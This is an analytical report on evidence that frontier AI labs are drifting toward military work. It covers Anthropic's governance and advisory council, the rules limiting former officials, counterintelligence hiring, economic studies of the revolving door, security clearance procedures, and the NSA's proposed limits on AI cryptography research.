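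Accounts differ on how much the Trust could do in a serious dispute. Bilanz reports that it can block company decisions, while Anthropic's original description gives it only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, although he expects the Trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left.

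Fontaine's seat as a trustee is weak evidence of Anthropic's direction. To use it to push the company toward closer work with the Pentagon, he would have to persuade his fellow trustees to choose directors who agreed with him, and those directors would then have to prevail over the founders. Talking privately to the chief executive would be quicker, and he wouldn't need to be a trustee to do that. The seat could become more important if the founders leave.

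Counting members with defense ties can easily make a body like the Trust sound military. As of October 2026, its other members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs spent six years as Harvard's dean of science, and Anthropic presented him as a scientist who understands evidence and how AI is changing research. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that he also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense and technology. Someone could therefore accurately write that half the trustees have advised the government on defense.

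Anthropic's directors have more power than its trustees and are less closely linked to the military. Anthropic lists Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, as a director, along with current or former heads of companies such as Netflix and Novartis. Liddell's appointment may help Anthropic with the Trump administration, but his White House post was not a military or intelligence job.

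Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council has the most impressive list of names and the least formal power. Its announcement in August 2025 gave the 11 members no vote and no authority over products, contracts or research. By the former posts that Intelligence Community News listed, they fall into these groups:

- Four held senior posts in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies: Patrick Shanahan, former acting secretary of defense; David Cohen, former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, former head of cybersecurity at the NSA; and Christopher Fonzone, former chief lawyer to the Director of National Intelligence.
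- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby each ran the agency in the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons.
- Roy Blunt and Jon Tester are former senators. Blunt sat on the intelligence committee, and Tester chaired the subcommittee that writes the defense budget.
- Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken advised congressional leaders on national security, Hodges for a Republican and Kuiken for a Democrat.
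- Fontaine is the eleventh, so a researcher who adds up the members of the council and the Trust will count him twice.

The purpose of Anthropic's advisory council is better evidence of militarization than its membership, because the council was openly meant to increase government use of Anthropic's AI by helping to find new applications for the US government and its allies. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Gov and won its Pentagon contract, so its national security business was already public knowledge. The mix of Democrats and Republicans suggests that Anthropic also wanted support from both parties.

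When Anthropic announced its national security advisory council in August 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar one, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. Comparing the labs by advisory councils alone would have made Anthropic look by far the most militarized, but it would have missed the former head of the NSA who was a voting member of OpenAI's board.

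### What former officials may not do

US law limits what former officials can do for a new employer, though less than many people assume. The main statute is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It generally leaves people free to take the job and instead makes certain contacts with the government a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, or five years if the violation is willful. The main limits on people who leave the executive branch are these:

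- They may never contact the government on their employer's behalf, with the aim of influencing it, about a specific matter in which they took a personal and substantial part as officials. A specific matter is one that involves identifiable parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit.
- For two years, they may not make such contacts about specific matters that were pending under their official responsibility during their last year in government, even if they did no work on them.
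- For one year, senior officials, a group that includes all generals and admirals, may not contact their former department or agency to seek official action for someone else on any subject. For the most senior, such as cabinet secretaries, the period is two years and the ban also covers top officials in other departments.

This statute mostly allows former officials to help a new employer behind the scenes. For example, a Pentagon engineer who tests a model from Marram, the invented lab, before the Pentagon buys it and then joins the company is permanently barred from calling the Pentagon to argue about that contract. But from her first day, she may tell Marram's sales team which problems worried the testers most, as long as she reveals nothing classified or otherwise protected. She may also help a colleague write a letter that the colleague signs. If she had been the official who awarded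 the contract, and it was worth more than $10 million, a separate procurement law would have barred her from accepting pay from Marram for a year.

Senior military officers face a stricter rule. Since 2018, those who retire with three or four stars may not lobby the Pentagon for two years, or help someone else prepare to lobby it. Nakasone was a four-star general until early 2024, so he could not legally have lobbied the Pentagon for OpenAI when the company won its first large contract in June 2025. He could still have told his fellow directors how the Pentagon works.

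Former members of Congress face different limits. Senators may not lobby Congress for two years after they leave. Tester left the Senate in January 2025 and joined Anthropic's advisory council that August. He was therefore free at that point to approach the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf, but not the Senate subcommittee he used to chair.

These rules help an observer judge how a new hire could be useful. In the first year, a senior official mostly brings know-how, because the law bars direct appeals to the old agency. Access to former colleagues becomes more valuable later, when the hire is no longer news. If a lab wins a contract from an agency within months of hiring one of that agency's senior officials, the official may have helped shape the bid, but a direct appeal to former colleagues is a less likely explanation than it first appears.

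### Hiring against foreign spies

Labs also hire from intelligence agencies to protect themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI had also divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs.

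The labs have had good reason to worry about spying. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October for planting a listening device in a company conference room. It also gives hiring figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to early November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The Revolving Door Project's tracker also lists 22 people at OpenAI, but the match is a coincidence. Revelio's figure counts new employees by the work they do, whatever their previous employer, while the tracker counts people by the administration they served.

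Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the recruitment. The French publication reported that AI companies were hiring former intelligence chiefs to win public contracts and reassure the administration while their stock market values were at risk. Both explanations could be correct for different people. A former deputy director of the CIA is more useful for gaining access to officials in Washington than for reading access logs, a task better suited to a career investigator. Press accounts tend not to distinguish between the two groups. Ma, for example, mentions Cohen and Luber in the same paragraph as Anthropic's counterintelligence hires, although the company did not assign counterintelligence work to their advisory council.

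A simple count of former intelligence officials gives equal weight to a former CIA officer who looks for spies among a lab's staff and one who sells the lab's models to the CIA. Labs with valuable secrets commonly make the security hire whether or not they work for the military, so its likelihood ratio for military use or special access is close to 1. Labs with no interest in government customers rarely make the sales hire. Job titles, reporting lines and outside contacts are usually enough to tell the two apart.

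A security clearance requirement in a job advertisement does not by itself show that the job involves classified AI work. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior global security investigator required a US clearance, at least eight years of experience and skill with software that detects unusual behavior by employees, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The job involves hunting for internal threats, checking suppliers and sometimes dealing with law enforcement. An investigator with a clearance can receive classified warnings about foreign spies, which would explain the requirement even if no military product were involved.

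Counterintelligence staff could still have some influence on a lab's direction. They talk regularly to government agencies, and an agency with concerns about the lab's research might raise them through these staff. The reports of these hires contain no example of this.

Between 2025 and 2026, annual counterintelligence hiring grew about 2.4 times at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the same period, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models, while OpenAI signed a new agreement for classified work. Two companies are too few to prove much, but fear of spies explains the similar growth in hiring better than military demand does.

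## Statistical studies of former officials and defense contracts

There are too few frontier labs to test statistically whether hiring former officials brings them military business. Economists have run such tests on thousands of other companies and mostly found that those with former officials win more government contracts. It is much less clear that the officials are the reason, because companies that expect government work also hire people who know the government.

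### Share prices and Pentagon appointments

*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) estimates what a tie between a company and the Pentagon is worth from how the company's share price moves when the tie is announced. Luechinger and Moser traced the careers of 383 people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama chose for Pentagon posts that require Senate confirmation. They found 85 usable announcements that someone with recent ties to a listed company would go to the Pentagon, and 85 that a listed company had taken on a former appointee. For each announcement, they estimated how the company's shares would normally have moved that day, given the movement of the whole market, and treated the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the effect of the news.

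Shares rose 0.82% more than expected when someone connected to the company got a Pentagon post, and 0.79% more than expected when a company hired a former appointee. For a company worth $50 billion, either rise is about $400 million. The result for Pentagon appointments held up under several checks, including one that allowed for movements in the company's industry, and it remains in the published version, *The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014). The result for hiring former appointees was only marginally significant and depended partly on a few extreme cases.

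Luechinger and Moser wrote that it was hard to think of explanations for the share price gains other than conflicts of interest. That seems too strong, especially for companies that hire former officials. Investors would also value honest expertise, and they may learn from the hire that a company plans to pursue government work. Still, the gains seem to depend on who is appointed. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, found that shares in large US companies also rose when the companies nominated politically connected directors. According to Luechinger and Moser, the same companies' shares did not rise for comparable nominees without connections.

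This method is of little use for studying the labs themselves. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Paul Nakasone joined its board, and Google and Meta are so large that one hire in their AI divisions would hardly affect their share prices.

### Contracts before and after a hire

The largest study, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), looks at contracts directly. Emery and Faccio followed 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 US companies from 2000 to 2018, and matched the companies to contracts with 187 federal agencies. For each pair of company and agency, they compared the years around when the company hired a former official from the agency with the period three or more years earlier. They accounted for the company's overall growth and for changes in what the agency spent on the company's industry, so neither can explain the results.

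Emery and Faccio found that an agency was 2.2 percentage points more likely to sign a contract with a company in the year after the company hired someone who had left the agency within the previous two years. The average probability across all company-agency pairs was about 2.75%, so this was a relative increase of 82%. They found no such increase when the official had left government more than two years before. Officials in that group had typically been out of government for 14 years.

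The result for recent officials corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.9. An observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency will sign a contract with Marram, the invented lab, should raise that estimate to about 44% after learning that Marram has given a top job to someone who just left the agency. The conversion is rough because most of the pairs in the study involve companies with little prospect of selling to the agency. But it suggests that a recent senior hire is moderately good evidence of a coming contract, though much weaker than the job advertisements for a classified network in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 12.

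*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) examines military ties using 270,143 contracts that 27 governments in Europe and elsewhere awarded from 2009 to 2017. The United States was not included. Defense contracts were about 40% larger when the company had a former member of the buying country's military on its board or in management. The difference was 88% for high-ranking veterans and 26% for others. Contracts outside defense showed no such difference.

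These figures probably overstate what a general adds, because Cumming and colleagues compared different companies. They adjusted for size, industry and several other characteristics, but a company that builds warships will still win larger contracts than one that supplies navy uniforms, and will also have more use for an admiral. The American figure might also be lower because government ties in general added less where the buying government was more effective. Cumming and colleagues found that the gain in contract value fell from 63% to 9% when effectiveness rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between the countries.

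### Companies that already expect government work

A company that expects to sell to the Air Force has good reason to hire someone from the Air Force. If the company then wins a contract, the hire will seem to have caused it, even though the company made the hire because it expected the contract. Economists call this reverse causation.

Emery and Faccio found that the probability of a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the official arrived. They suggest that companies were hiring people to manage contracts they had just won or expected to win. When they compared these companies with similar ones that had made no such hire, the increase before the hire shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the increase after it remained. Their method still cannot rule out that a company decided to seek contracts from a particular agency and hired from it for that reason.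 They call their main findings descriptive.

Other researchers have addressed this problem by studying changes that companies did not choose. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) uses the 1994 election, in which Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Companies whose directors had Republican ties then gained contracts, and those whose directors had Democratic ties lost them. The companies could not have picked those directors in response to the result. The results held after the researchers controlled for industry and other company characteristics, which makes it less likely that Republicans simply wanted to buy more of what Republican-connected companies sold. Because the ties were to political parties, the study is better evidence about former politicians than about former Pentagon staff.

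In a similar test, Cumming and colleagues found that companies became less likely to win government contracts after a manager or director who had worked for a government died or retired past age 65. Emery and Faccio found no clear drop after former officials left, but they counted departures of every kind, including those of people who may have left because the government work had already dwindled.

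The third approach uses a sudden rise in demand. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) compared Pentagon contracts before and after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which no company could have anticipated in its hiring. Companies that lobbied received contracts worth about a third more than companies that did not, and the pattern was similar for companies with government connections on their boards. The advantage appeared mainly where companies had little ability to support the war effort efficiently and where contracts got less scrutiny, which makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon was simply choosing the best suppliers. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, they acknowledged that their data could not establish cause and effect. The connected companies may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture.

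Together, these studies make it likely that some ties bring in contracts. It is unknown how much of the 82% increase the officials themselves caused.

Reverse causation is less of a problem for an observer of AI labs than for an economist. If a lab hires a Pentagon official because it is about to sign a Pentagon contract, the hire is still good evidence of the contract. But the observer can't conclude that the official brought the contract about, or that the lab would have stayed out of military work without that person. Joseph Larson's move to OpenAI, a month after its $200 million contract, accompanied the contract but did not cause it.

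### Buying connections and buying expertise

A former official can help a company through connections to old colleagues or through expertise in how an agency buys. The difference matters for militarization because expertise mostly helps a lab sell what it has, while the agency can also use personal connections to make requests of the lab.

The worst kind of connection is a trade of favors, in which an official helps a company and later gets a job there. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, agreed to an inflated price for leasing tanker aircraft from Boeing before taking a job at the company, and went to prison for it. If such trades were common, a company's contracts should increase before it hires an official, especially a powerful one. Emery and Faccio studied presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after an election, when many appointees expect to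 lose their posts. They found no increase in contracts in the two years before the move and concluded that companies hired the appointees mainly for their knowledge.

Their evidence counts against favors as the main explanation. But because their definition of knowledge includes personal contacts at the agency, the evidence doesn't show whether companies benefit from former officials' expertise or their contacts. Expertise and contacts both fade with time, so the weak results for people who left government long ago fit either explanation. The 1994 election separates the two better, because directors knew as much about government purchasing after the vote as before it. The shift in contracts toward companies with ties to the winners therefore points to connections.

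Eliet-Doillet (2025), in *From D.C. to VC*, used the rules on contacting former colleagues to study more than 400 former officials who took senior jobs at venture capital firms, which invest in startups and often sit on their boards. For one year, these officials were banned from approaching their old office but could approach others, including some in the same department. She found that during the ban, startups won awards from other offices but almost none from the official's old office. They began to win awards there once the ban ended.

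If only expertise mattered, the old office should have been the easiest customer from the start, since officials know their own office best and purchasing procedures are similar throughout a department. The delay therefore suggests that access matters there, while the early awards elsewhere suggest that expertise matters too. Startups may also have contributed to the delay by avoiding the old office for a year out of caution, even where the former official could legally have helped behind the scenes.

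Eliet-Doillet also estimated that startups with one of these officials as a director or lead investor won about $1 million more in federal awards over five years, compared with an average of $0.26 million. To deal with reverse causation, she used the partial government shutdown that ended in January 2019, which pushed some officials to look for other work regardless of what startups wanted. But Congress had already funded the Pentagon for that year, so her estimate may be more reliable for civilian officials than for military ones.

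Her most useful result for reading lab rosters is that startups a firm added to its portfolio after hiring the official gained between $0.82 million and $2.47 million in awards. Startups already in the portfolio gained little, although they could get the same advice. The officials seem to have been better at picking companies that would win awards than at helping companies win them. A former Pentagon official with offers from several AI companies may likewise choose the one with the best prospects in government. That choice would then be evidence about the lab even if the official never influenced a contract.

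There is less evidence that a former official's rank matters most. Cumming and colleagues found much larger defense contracts at companies with high-ranking veterans, but Luechinger and Moser found no sign that investors valued the Pentagon's top former officials more than other former appointees. How recently someone left an agency may be a better guide to future contracts than rank. On this evidence, a contracting official who left the Air Force last spring is at least as good a sign of a coming Air Force contract as a general who retired ten years ago.

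### Former Pentagon staff at the largest contractors

Lists of former officials at AI labs look short compared with those of traditional defense companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used Pentagon and tax records to count former Pentagon staff at 14 major contractors in 2019. It found 37,032 people who had left the Pentagon since 2014. Of these, 1,718 had been senior officials or had worked on acquisitions, including 102 generals, admirals and senior civilians, according to Military.com's *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021).

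That is an average of about 123 senior or acquisition officials per contractor, while the Lever investigation described nine people at OpenAI who had ever worked at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The gap is smaller after adjusting for company size. At a contractor with 100,000 employees, 123 people would be about one in 800, and six people would be roughly the same share of a lab with 5,000 employees. A lab could have as many former officials for its size as a defense company while doing far less military work.

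In the GAO figures, more than 95% of the former Pentagon staff at the 14 contractors, about 35,000 people, had been neither senior officials nor acquisition officials. People in those two groups were somewhat less likely than others who left the Pentagon to end up at these contractors (1.7% compared with 2.5%). Lists of lab hires compiled from news reports and public biographies name prominent people and leave out the labs' equivalent of those 35,000.

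In an earlier report, *Defense Contracting* (2008), GAO found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. The contractors themselves had identified only 1,263, according to *Revolving Door Needs Repair* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. At least 422 of the 2,435 could have been working on contracts related to their former agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reporters who study AI labs have no tax records to check their counts against, so those counts are best treated as minimums.

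Former officials are also common at companies that are not defense contractors. In Emery and Faccio's data, about 52% of companies in an average year had at least one former federal official in a top job, and 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving government. In the information industry, which includes much of the software business, 19% had such a recent arrival. About 6% of all companies had a recent arrival from the Pentagon. Having a former official on its board therefore puts a lab in the majority, but it is less common to have just hired a top executive from the Pentagon.

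### Applying the results to frontier labs

These researchers measured contracts and share prices. Contracts are reasonable evidence of military use, but none of the studies recorded whether an agency got a product earlier than other customers or whether a company changed its research to suit an agency. The likelihood ratio of 1.9 therefore can't be applied to special access or direction. Emery and Faccio came closest to studying unusual terms. They found that a contract's price was about twice as likely to rise later if the company had a recent former official in a top job when it signed, mostly in simple contracts, where complexity did little to explain the increase. Those increases benefited the company, whereas special access benefits the agency.

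The effect on contracts may also be smaller for labs. Cumming and colleagues found that ties made more difference when more companies bid, and the Pentagon has few frontier labs to choose from. In June and July 2025 it gave four of them contracts with the same $200 million ceiling, although their known ties differed considerably. Former officials may have affected how quickly each lab completed the paperwork, but they can hardly explain which labs the Pentagon chose.

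Frontier labs sell mostly to businesses and consumers. Most of the companies in Emery and Faccio's sample were not specialist defense contractors either, so their result on contracts should apply to labs better than estimates based only on defense contracts. But the labs' commercial customers matter more for whether the military can direct their work than for whether it uses their products. A lab that wins a military contract after hiring a former official still earns most of its money elsewhere, so it can refuse the military's demands more easily than a shipbuilder whose main customer is the navy. Eliet-Doillet's results for startups are also a poor guide to this kind of influence, because an extra $1 million can change what a small company works on but is trivial to OpenAI.

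The timing of product development also differs. When a military orders a new aircraft, it writes the requirements before anyone builds it, and a company that has hired the right former official may be able to influence them. A lab trains a general model for all its customers, usually before a former official starts discussing a contract. The official can still affect the price, the permitted uses and any changes for classified networks, and special access would arise in those terms. Any influence over what the lab builds would have to be on later models, and a study that counts contracts would miss that influence.

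## Security clearances for lab staff

US rules let a lab request a security clearance for an engineer only if the engineer needs classified information to do government work. A clearance is therefore better evidence of national security work than most hires are, since a lab can hire someone like a retired general for many reasons. However, less public information is available about clearances than about hires.

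Federal agencies let private companies handle classified information under the National Industrial Security Program. A facility clearance makes a company eligible to do classified work, and a separate personnel clearance covers one named employee. The government must grant both before the employee can see classified information on the company's behalf.

### How a company gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires a sponsor, which can be an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor can start the process while companies are still competing for a contract, so a clearance shows that someone had classified work in mind for the company, but not that the company won any. The government can end the clearance once the company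 no longer needs it.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2023), which handles facility clearances for the Pentagon, tells companies that their key managers will need personnel clearances. eCFR's *Procedures* names three officials who must be cleared to the same level as the company: a senior manager who is accountable for the site and stays fully informed of its classified work, a security officer, and an insider threat official, who watches for employees who might leak or steal secrets. Other people with power over the company, such as directors and majority shareholders, either get clearances or accept formal exclusion. To exclude a director, the board records that the director will not have classified information and cannot harm the company's classified work.

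If a lab's chief executive, security officer and three directors all hold clearances, this may reflect one facility clearance rather than five separate ties. Excluding directors from classified information matters more for oversight, because an excluded director helps govern the company without knowing the details of its secret work.

The government also checks whether foreigners could use their influence over the company to gain access to secrets or disrupt classified work. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, the company declares its foreign interests on a standard form that covers the whole corporate family. Officials consider loans, contracts and foreign income as well as shares. They also consider the foreign country's record, including its history of spying on the United States.

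The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. If a foreign fund owns a small stake in Marram, the invented lab, and has no right to a board seat, Marram's board may only have to pass a resolution that shuts the fund out of classified information, which is little more than paperwork. If the fund can appoint a director, Marram may also have to add an outside director who is a US citizen with a clearance. If the fund controls Marram, the government may require the fund to hand its votes to government-approved US citizens, who then join the board. The security check would then change who runs the company, which could give the government some influence over its direction.

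### How an employee gets a clearance

The procedure for employees, which eCFR also sets out, has five main steps.

1. The company decides that an employee must have classified information to carry out a classified contract. It has to keep such requests to a minimum and may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". For a new recruit, it can start only after the candidate has accepted a written offer.
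2. Investigators look into the employee's past. The employee fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and investigators check records and sometimes conduct interviews. One tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret information. Another covers Top Secret information and "sensitive compartmented information", a category for especially delicate intelligence. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.
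3. Government adjudicators decide whether giving this person secrets is consistent with national security. They follow common guidelines on matters such as foreign ties, debts and drug use. An older version, eCFR (1998), describes the task as examining "a sufficient period of a person's life". The company supplies paperwork but does not make the decision.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government. Even then, the employee may receive only the information that the job requires, a condition known as need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance doesn't open every Top Secret file, and the responsible agencies decide separately whom to admit to compartmented intelligence and special programs.
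5. Vetting continues for as long as the employee holds the clearance. The government keeps checking, and the company has to report adverse information about the employee and suspicious approaches by outsiders. If the government suspends the clearance, the company must cut off access immediately.

If someone who has just left the Pentagon has a current clearance, and the original investigation was thorough enough for the new job, the government generally accepts the clearance without investigating again. The ban on stockpiling clearances covers only requests for new ones, so a lab can hire people who already have them. But the new job must require access to classified information, and the lab must have a facility clearance, so a former official who joins a lab may not be cleared to read classified information there. Paul Nakasone, for example, must have held a very high clearance as head of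 the NSA, but that doesn't establish that he can read classified information as a director of OpenAI.

A lab employee can also hold a clearance unrelated to the lab. If an agency takes on a lab's researcher as its own consultant, the agency handles the clearance itself, outside the program for companies.

Citizenship limits who can do this work. A company may request limited access for a foreign employee only in rare cases, when that person's unusual skills are urgently needed for a contract and no suitable U.S. citizen is readily available. Even then, the employee may not see Top Secret information, intelligence, or information about how the government secures its communications. A lab with many foreign researchers may therefore have to give classified work to people other than its leading experts on the problem.

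### What the government does not get

A clearance gives its holder access to government secrets, but it does not give the government access to the lab's models. If 50 of Marram's engineers hold Top Secret clearances, no agency gains a copy of Marram's model, an early look at the next one or a say in its training as a result. An agency would need a contract, a law or an informal agreement to get those things, and any of these is better evidence of special access and direction than the number of clearances.

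When a company accepts a facility clearance, the government gains some rights over it. Inspectors review its security regularly, sometimes without notice, and may examine all areas the company controls. The company must also arrange private interviews with employees and hand over personnel files when investigators ask for them. An inspector could learn a good deal about a lab this way, but these powers exist to protect classified information and don't include a right to use the lab's models or read its unpublished research.

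### Job advertisements and insider threats

A company may not use its facility clearance in advertising or promotion, so if a lab doesn't mention having one, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't. But companies may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, and these advertisements are among the few pieces of evidence outsiders can check. A lab that asks for an existing clearance probably wants someone on classified work soon. If it asks only that applicants be able to get one, it may still be hoping to win a contract.

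A clearance requirement is much stronger evidence of special access when the job is to run models on a classified network than when it is to hunt for spies, as in OpenAI's advertisement for a security investigator. A company with a facility clearance must run a program to detect insider threats, and the official in charge must have a clearance, so a cleared security team can be a by-product of classified work elsewhere in the company. In that case, the team suggests that the lab has or wants a facility clearance, but does not show how the military uses its models. Some companies get clearances through a Department of Homeland Security program for protecting critical infrastructure, which need not involve military work.

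Labs also vet their staff to protect their own secrets. In October 2026, after the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer over a listening device in a conference room, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers thought AI companies needed tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Government clearances would not have been an obvious solution, because a lab can request them only for people who need the government's secrets, and the conversations in OpenAI's conference rooms mostly concern the company's. To protect company secrets, a lab has to rely on its own background checks, locked rooms and monitoring.

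Government security clearances and a lab's own vetting can look alike from outside, because both involve background checks and limits on who sees what. Only a government clearance is a personnel tie, so a report that a lab has begun to screen its researchers more strictly is not evidence of militarization unless the government does the screening or sets the terms.

### OpenAI's cleared researchers

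OpenAI has made the most informative public statement about cleared lab staff. It promised that cleared engineers would help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", when it described its February 2026 agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI did not say how many staff were cleared or name them.

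The clause can be read as bringing OpenAI's staff into the military's work. Engineers working alongside classified users learn what those users want and adapt the system to it. The safety researchers could become part of the same effort, since OpenAI also wrote that they would "help improve systems over time". Because they would need government clearances to do the job, they might be reluctant to complain. They might also start to see the Pentagon's problems as the most important ones to study.

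On the other reading, the clause lets OpenAI supervise how the Pentagon uses its models. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, along with classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. It promised to use this arrangement to verify independently that the Pentagon did not cross OpenAI's red lines on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If a classifier flags a classified request, someone with a clearance has to read it to judge whether the flag is correct. Smith (2026) read the clause this way in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW*, writing that the cleared staff would help ensure compliance with the safeguards.

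Both readings can be right, since the same person could both fix product problems and review flagged requests. How much the researchers can supervise depends on what they can see, refuse and report.

Lab staff with clearances may not see enough to distinguish foreign intelligence from forbidden surveillance of Americans. Need-to-know applies to them as it does to everyone else, and the Pentagon could decide that a researcher has no need to know about a particular operation. The researcher might then see a request to summarize 200 intercepted messages without learning whose messages they are or what the military will do with the summary.

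It is also unclear how much power these researchers have to refuse. OpenAI kept full control of its safeguards, so it could presumably block a type of request, and it wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But it did not mention any right for a researcher to stop a particular use. Researchers who object can withdraw from classified work, but the rules require the company to report the withdrawal and the reason to the government. Someone who wants to work with classified information again might hesitate to create that record.

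Reporting a problem inside the company should be easier. A researcher could take it to a cleared colleague who needs to know, such as the senior manager who is required to stay informed about classified work. That manager could press for changes or recommend ending the contract. The researcher could not give classified details to OpenAI's uncleared safety staff, an excluded director or a journalist. The government runs hotlines where contractors' employees can report security irregularities without fear of reprisal, but they are poorly suited to a complaint that the Pentagon has broken its promises to a company. If OpenAI ended the agreement over a violation, the public might learn only that the agreement had ended.

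The supervisory reading would be more convincing if OpenAI published the contract's wording on the role of cleared staff. It quoted the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance but described this role only in its own words. It would also help to know whether the researchers report to the safety team or to the government business, whether they can read full records of use, and whether they can suspend the service themselves. OpenAI's staff could hardly supervise classified use without clearances, but holding clearances does not guarantee oversight.

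The clause adds almost nothing to the evidence of military use, because OpenAI announced classified military use in the same document. It is slightly better evidence of special access, since most customers don't get cleared engineers, although OpenAI denied supplying models with their safeguards removed. It is ambiguous as evidence of direction, because the cleared researchers could carry the Pentagon's wishes into OpenAI's research or help OpenAI hold the Pentagon to its terms.

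### Proposed clearances for AI cryptography

Reuters reported on December 6, 2026, that the NSA was considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold US clearances for sensitive cryptography work (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency also wanted to be the first to see any significant findings from AI code-breaking, and to limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption. The proposals came after AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

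Two anonymous sources described the plans to Reuters and said the NSA had shared them with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the plans would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. OpenAI declined to comment beyond an earlier statement, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond.

The government already restricts access to its own classified cryptographic information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor's employee must have US citizenship, a final clearance and a need to know. The new proposals would go further because they concern mathematics that the labs produce themselves. A lab mathematician can use the company's own model to find a flaw in a public encryption method without any government secrets, so the usual grounds for requesting a clearance are missing. The NSA would probably need to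 get the findings classified, bring the research under a government contract, or rely on some other legal authority.

Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

Under the NSA's proposals, labs would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or reserve the work for Americans. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Adjudicators would also gain power over individual careers. When an engineer on an ordinary defense contract loses a clearance, the lab can move them to a commercial project, but a cryptographer who lost one under the proposals might have to give up the most important part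 of the field.

In a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and agreed that the government should decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the proposed controls would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) found that major companies and independent experts also thought the controls would harm national security.

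### Conflicting accounts of a pause

Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei reported the request the same day but did not know whether all the labs had complied. Press reports also differ on OpenAI's role. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) relayed one report that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption, and another that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause.

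In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release as "best practice", in the present tense, which does not sound like a complete halt.

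These accounts can be reconciled. A lab could stop looking for new ways to break encryption but continue to test what each new model can do, and it might leave the pause out of a statement that it had discussed with the government. The NSA probably asked for a pause, since several news organizations reported it. How much work stopped at each company is less certain, because that evidence comes from anonymous sources.

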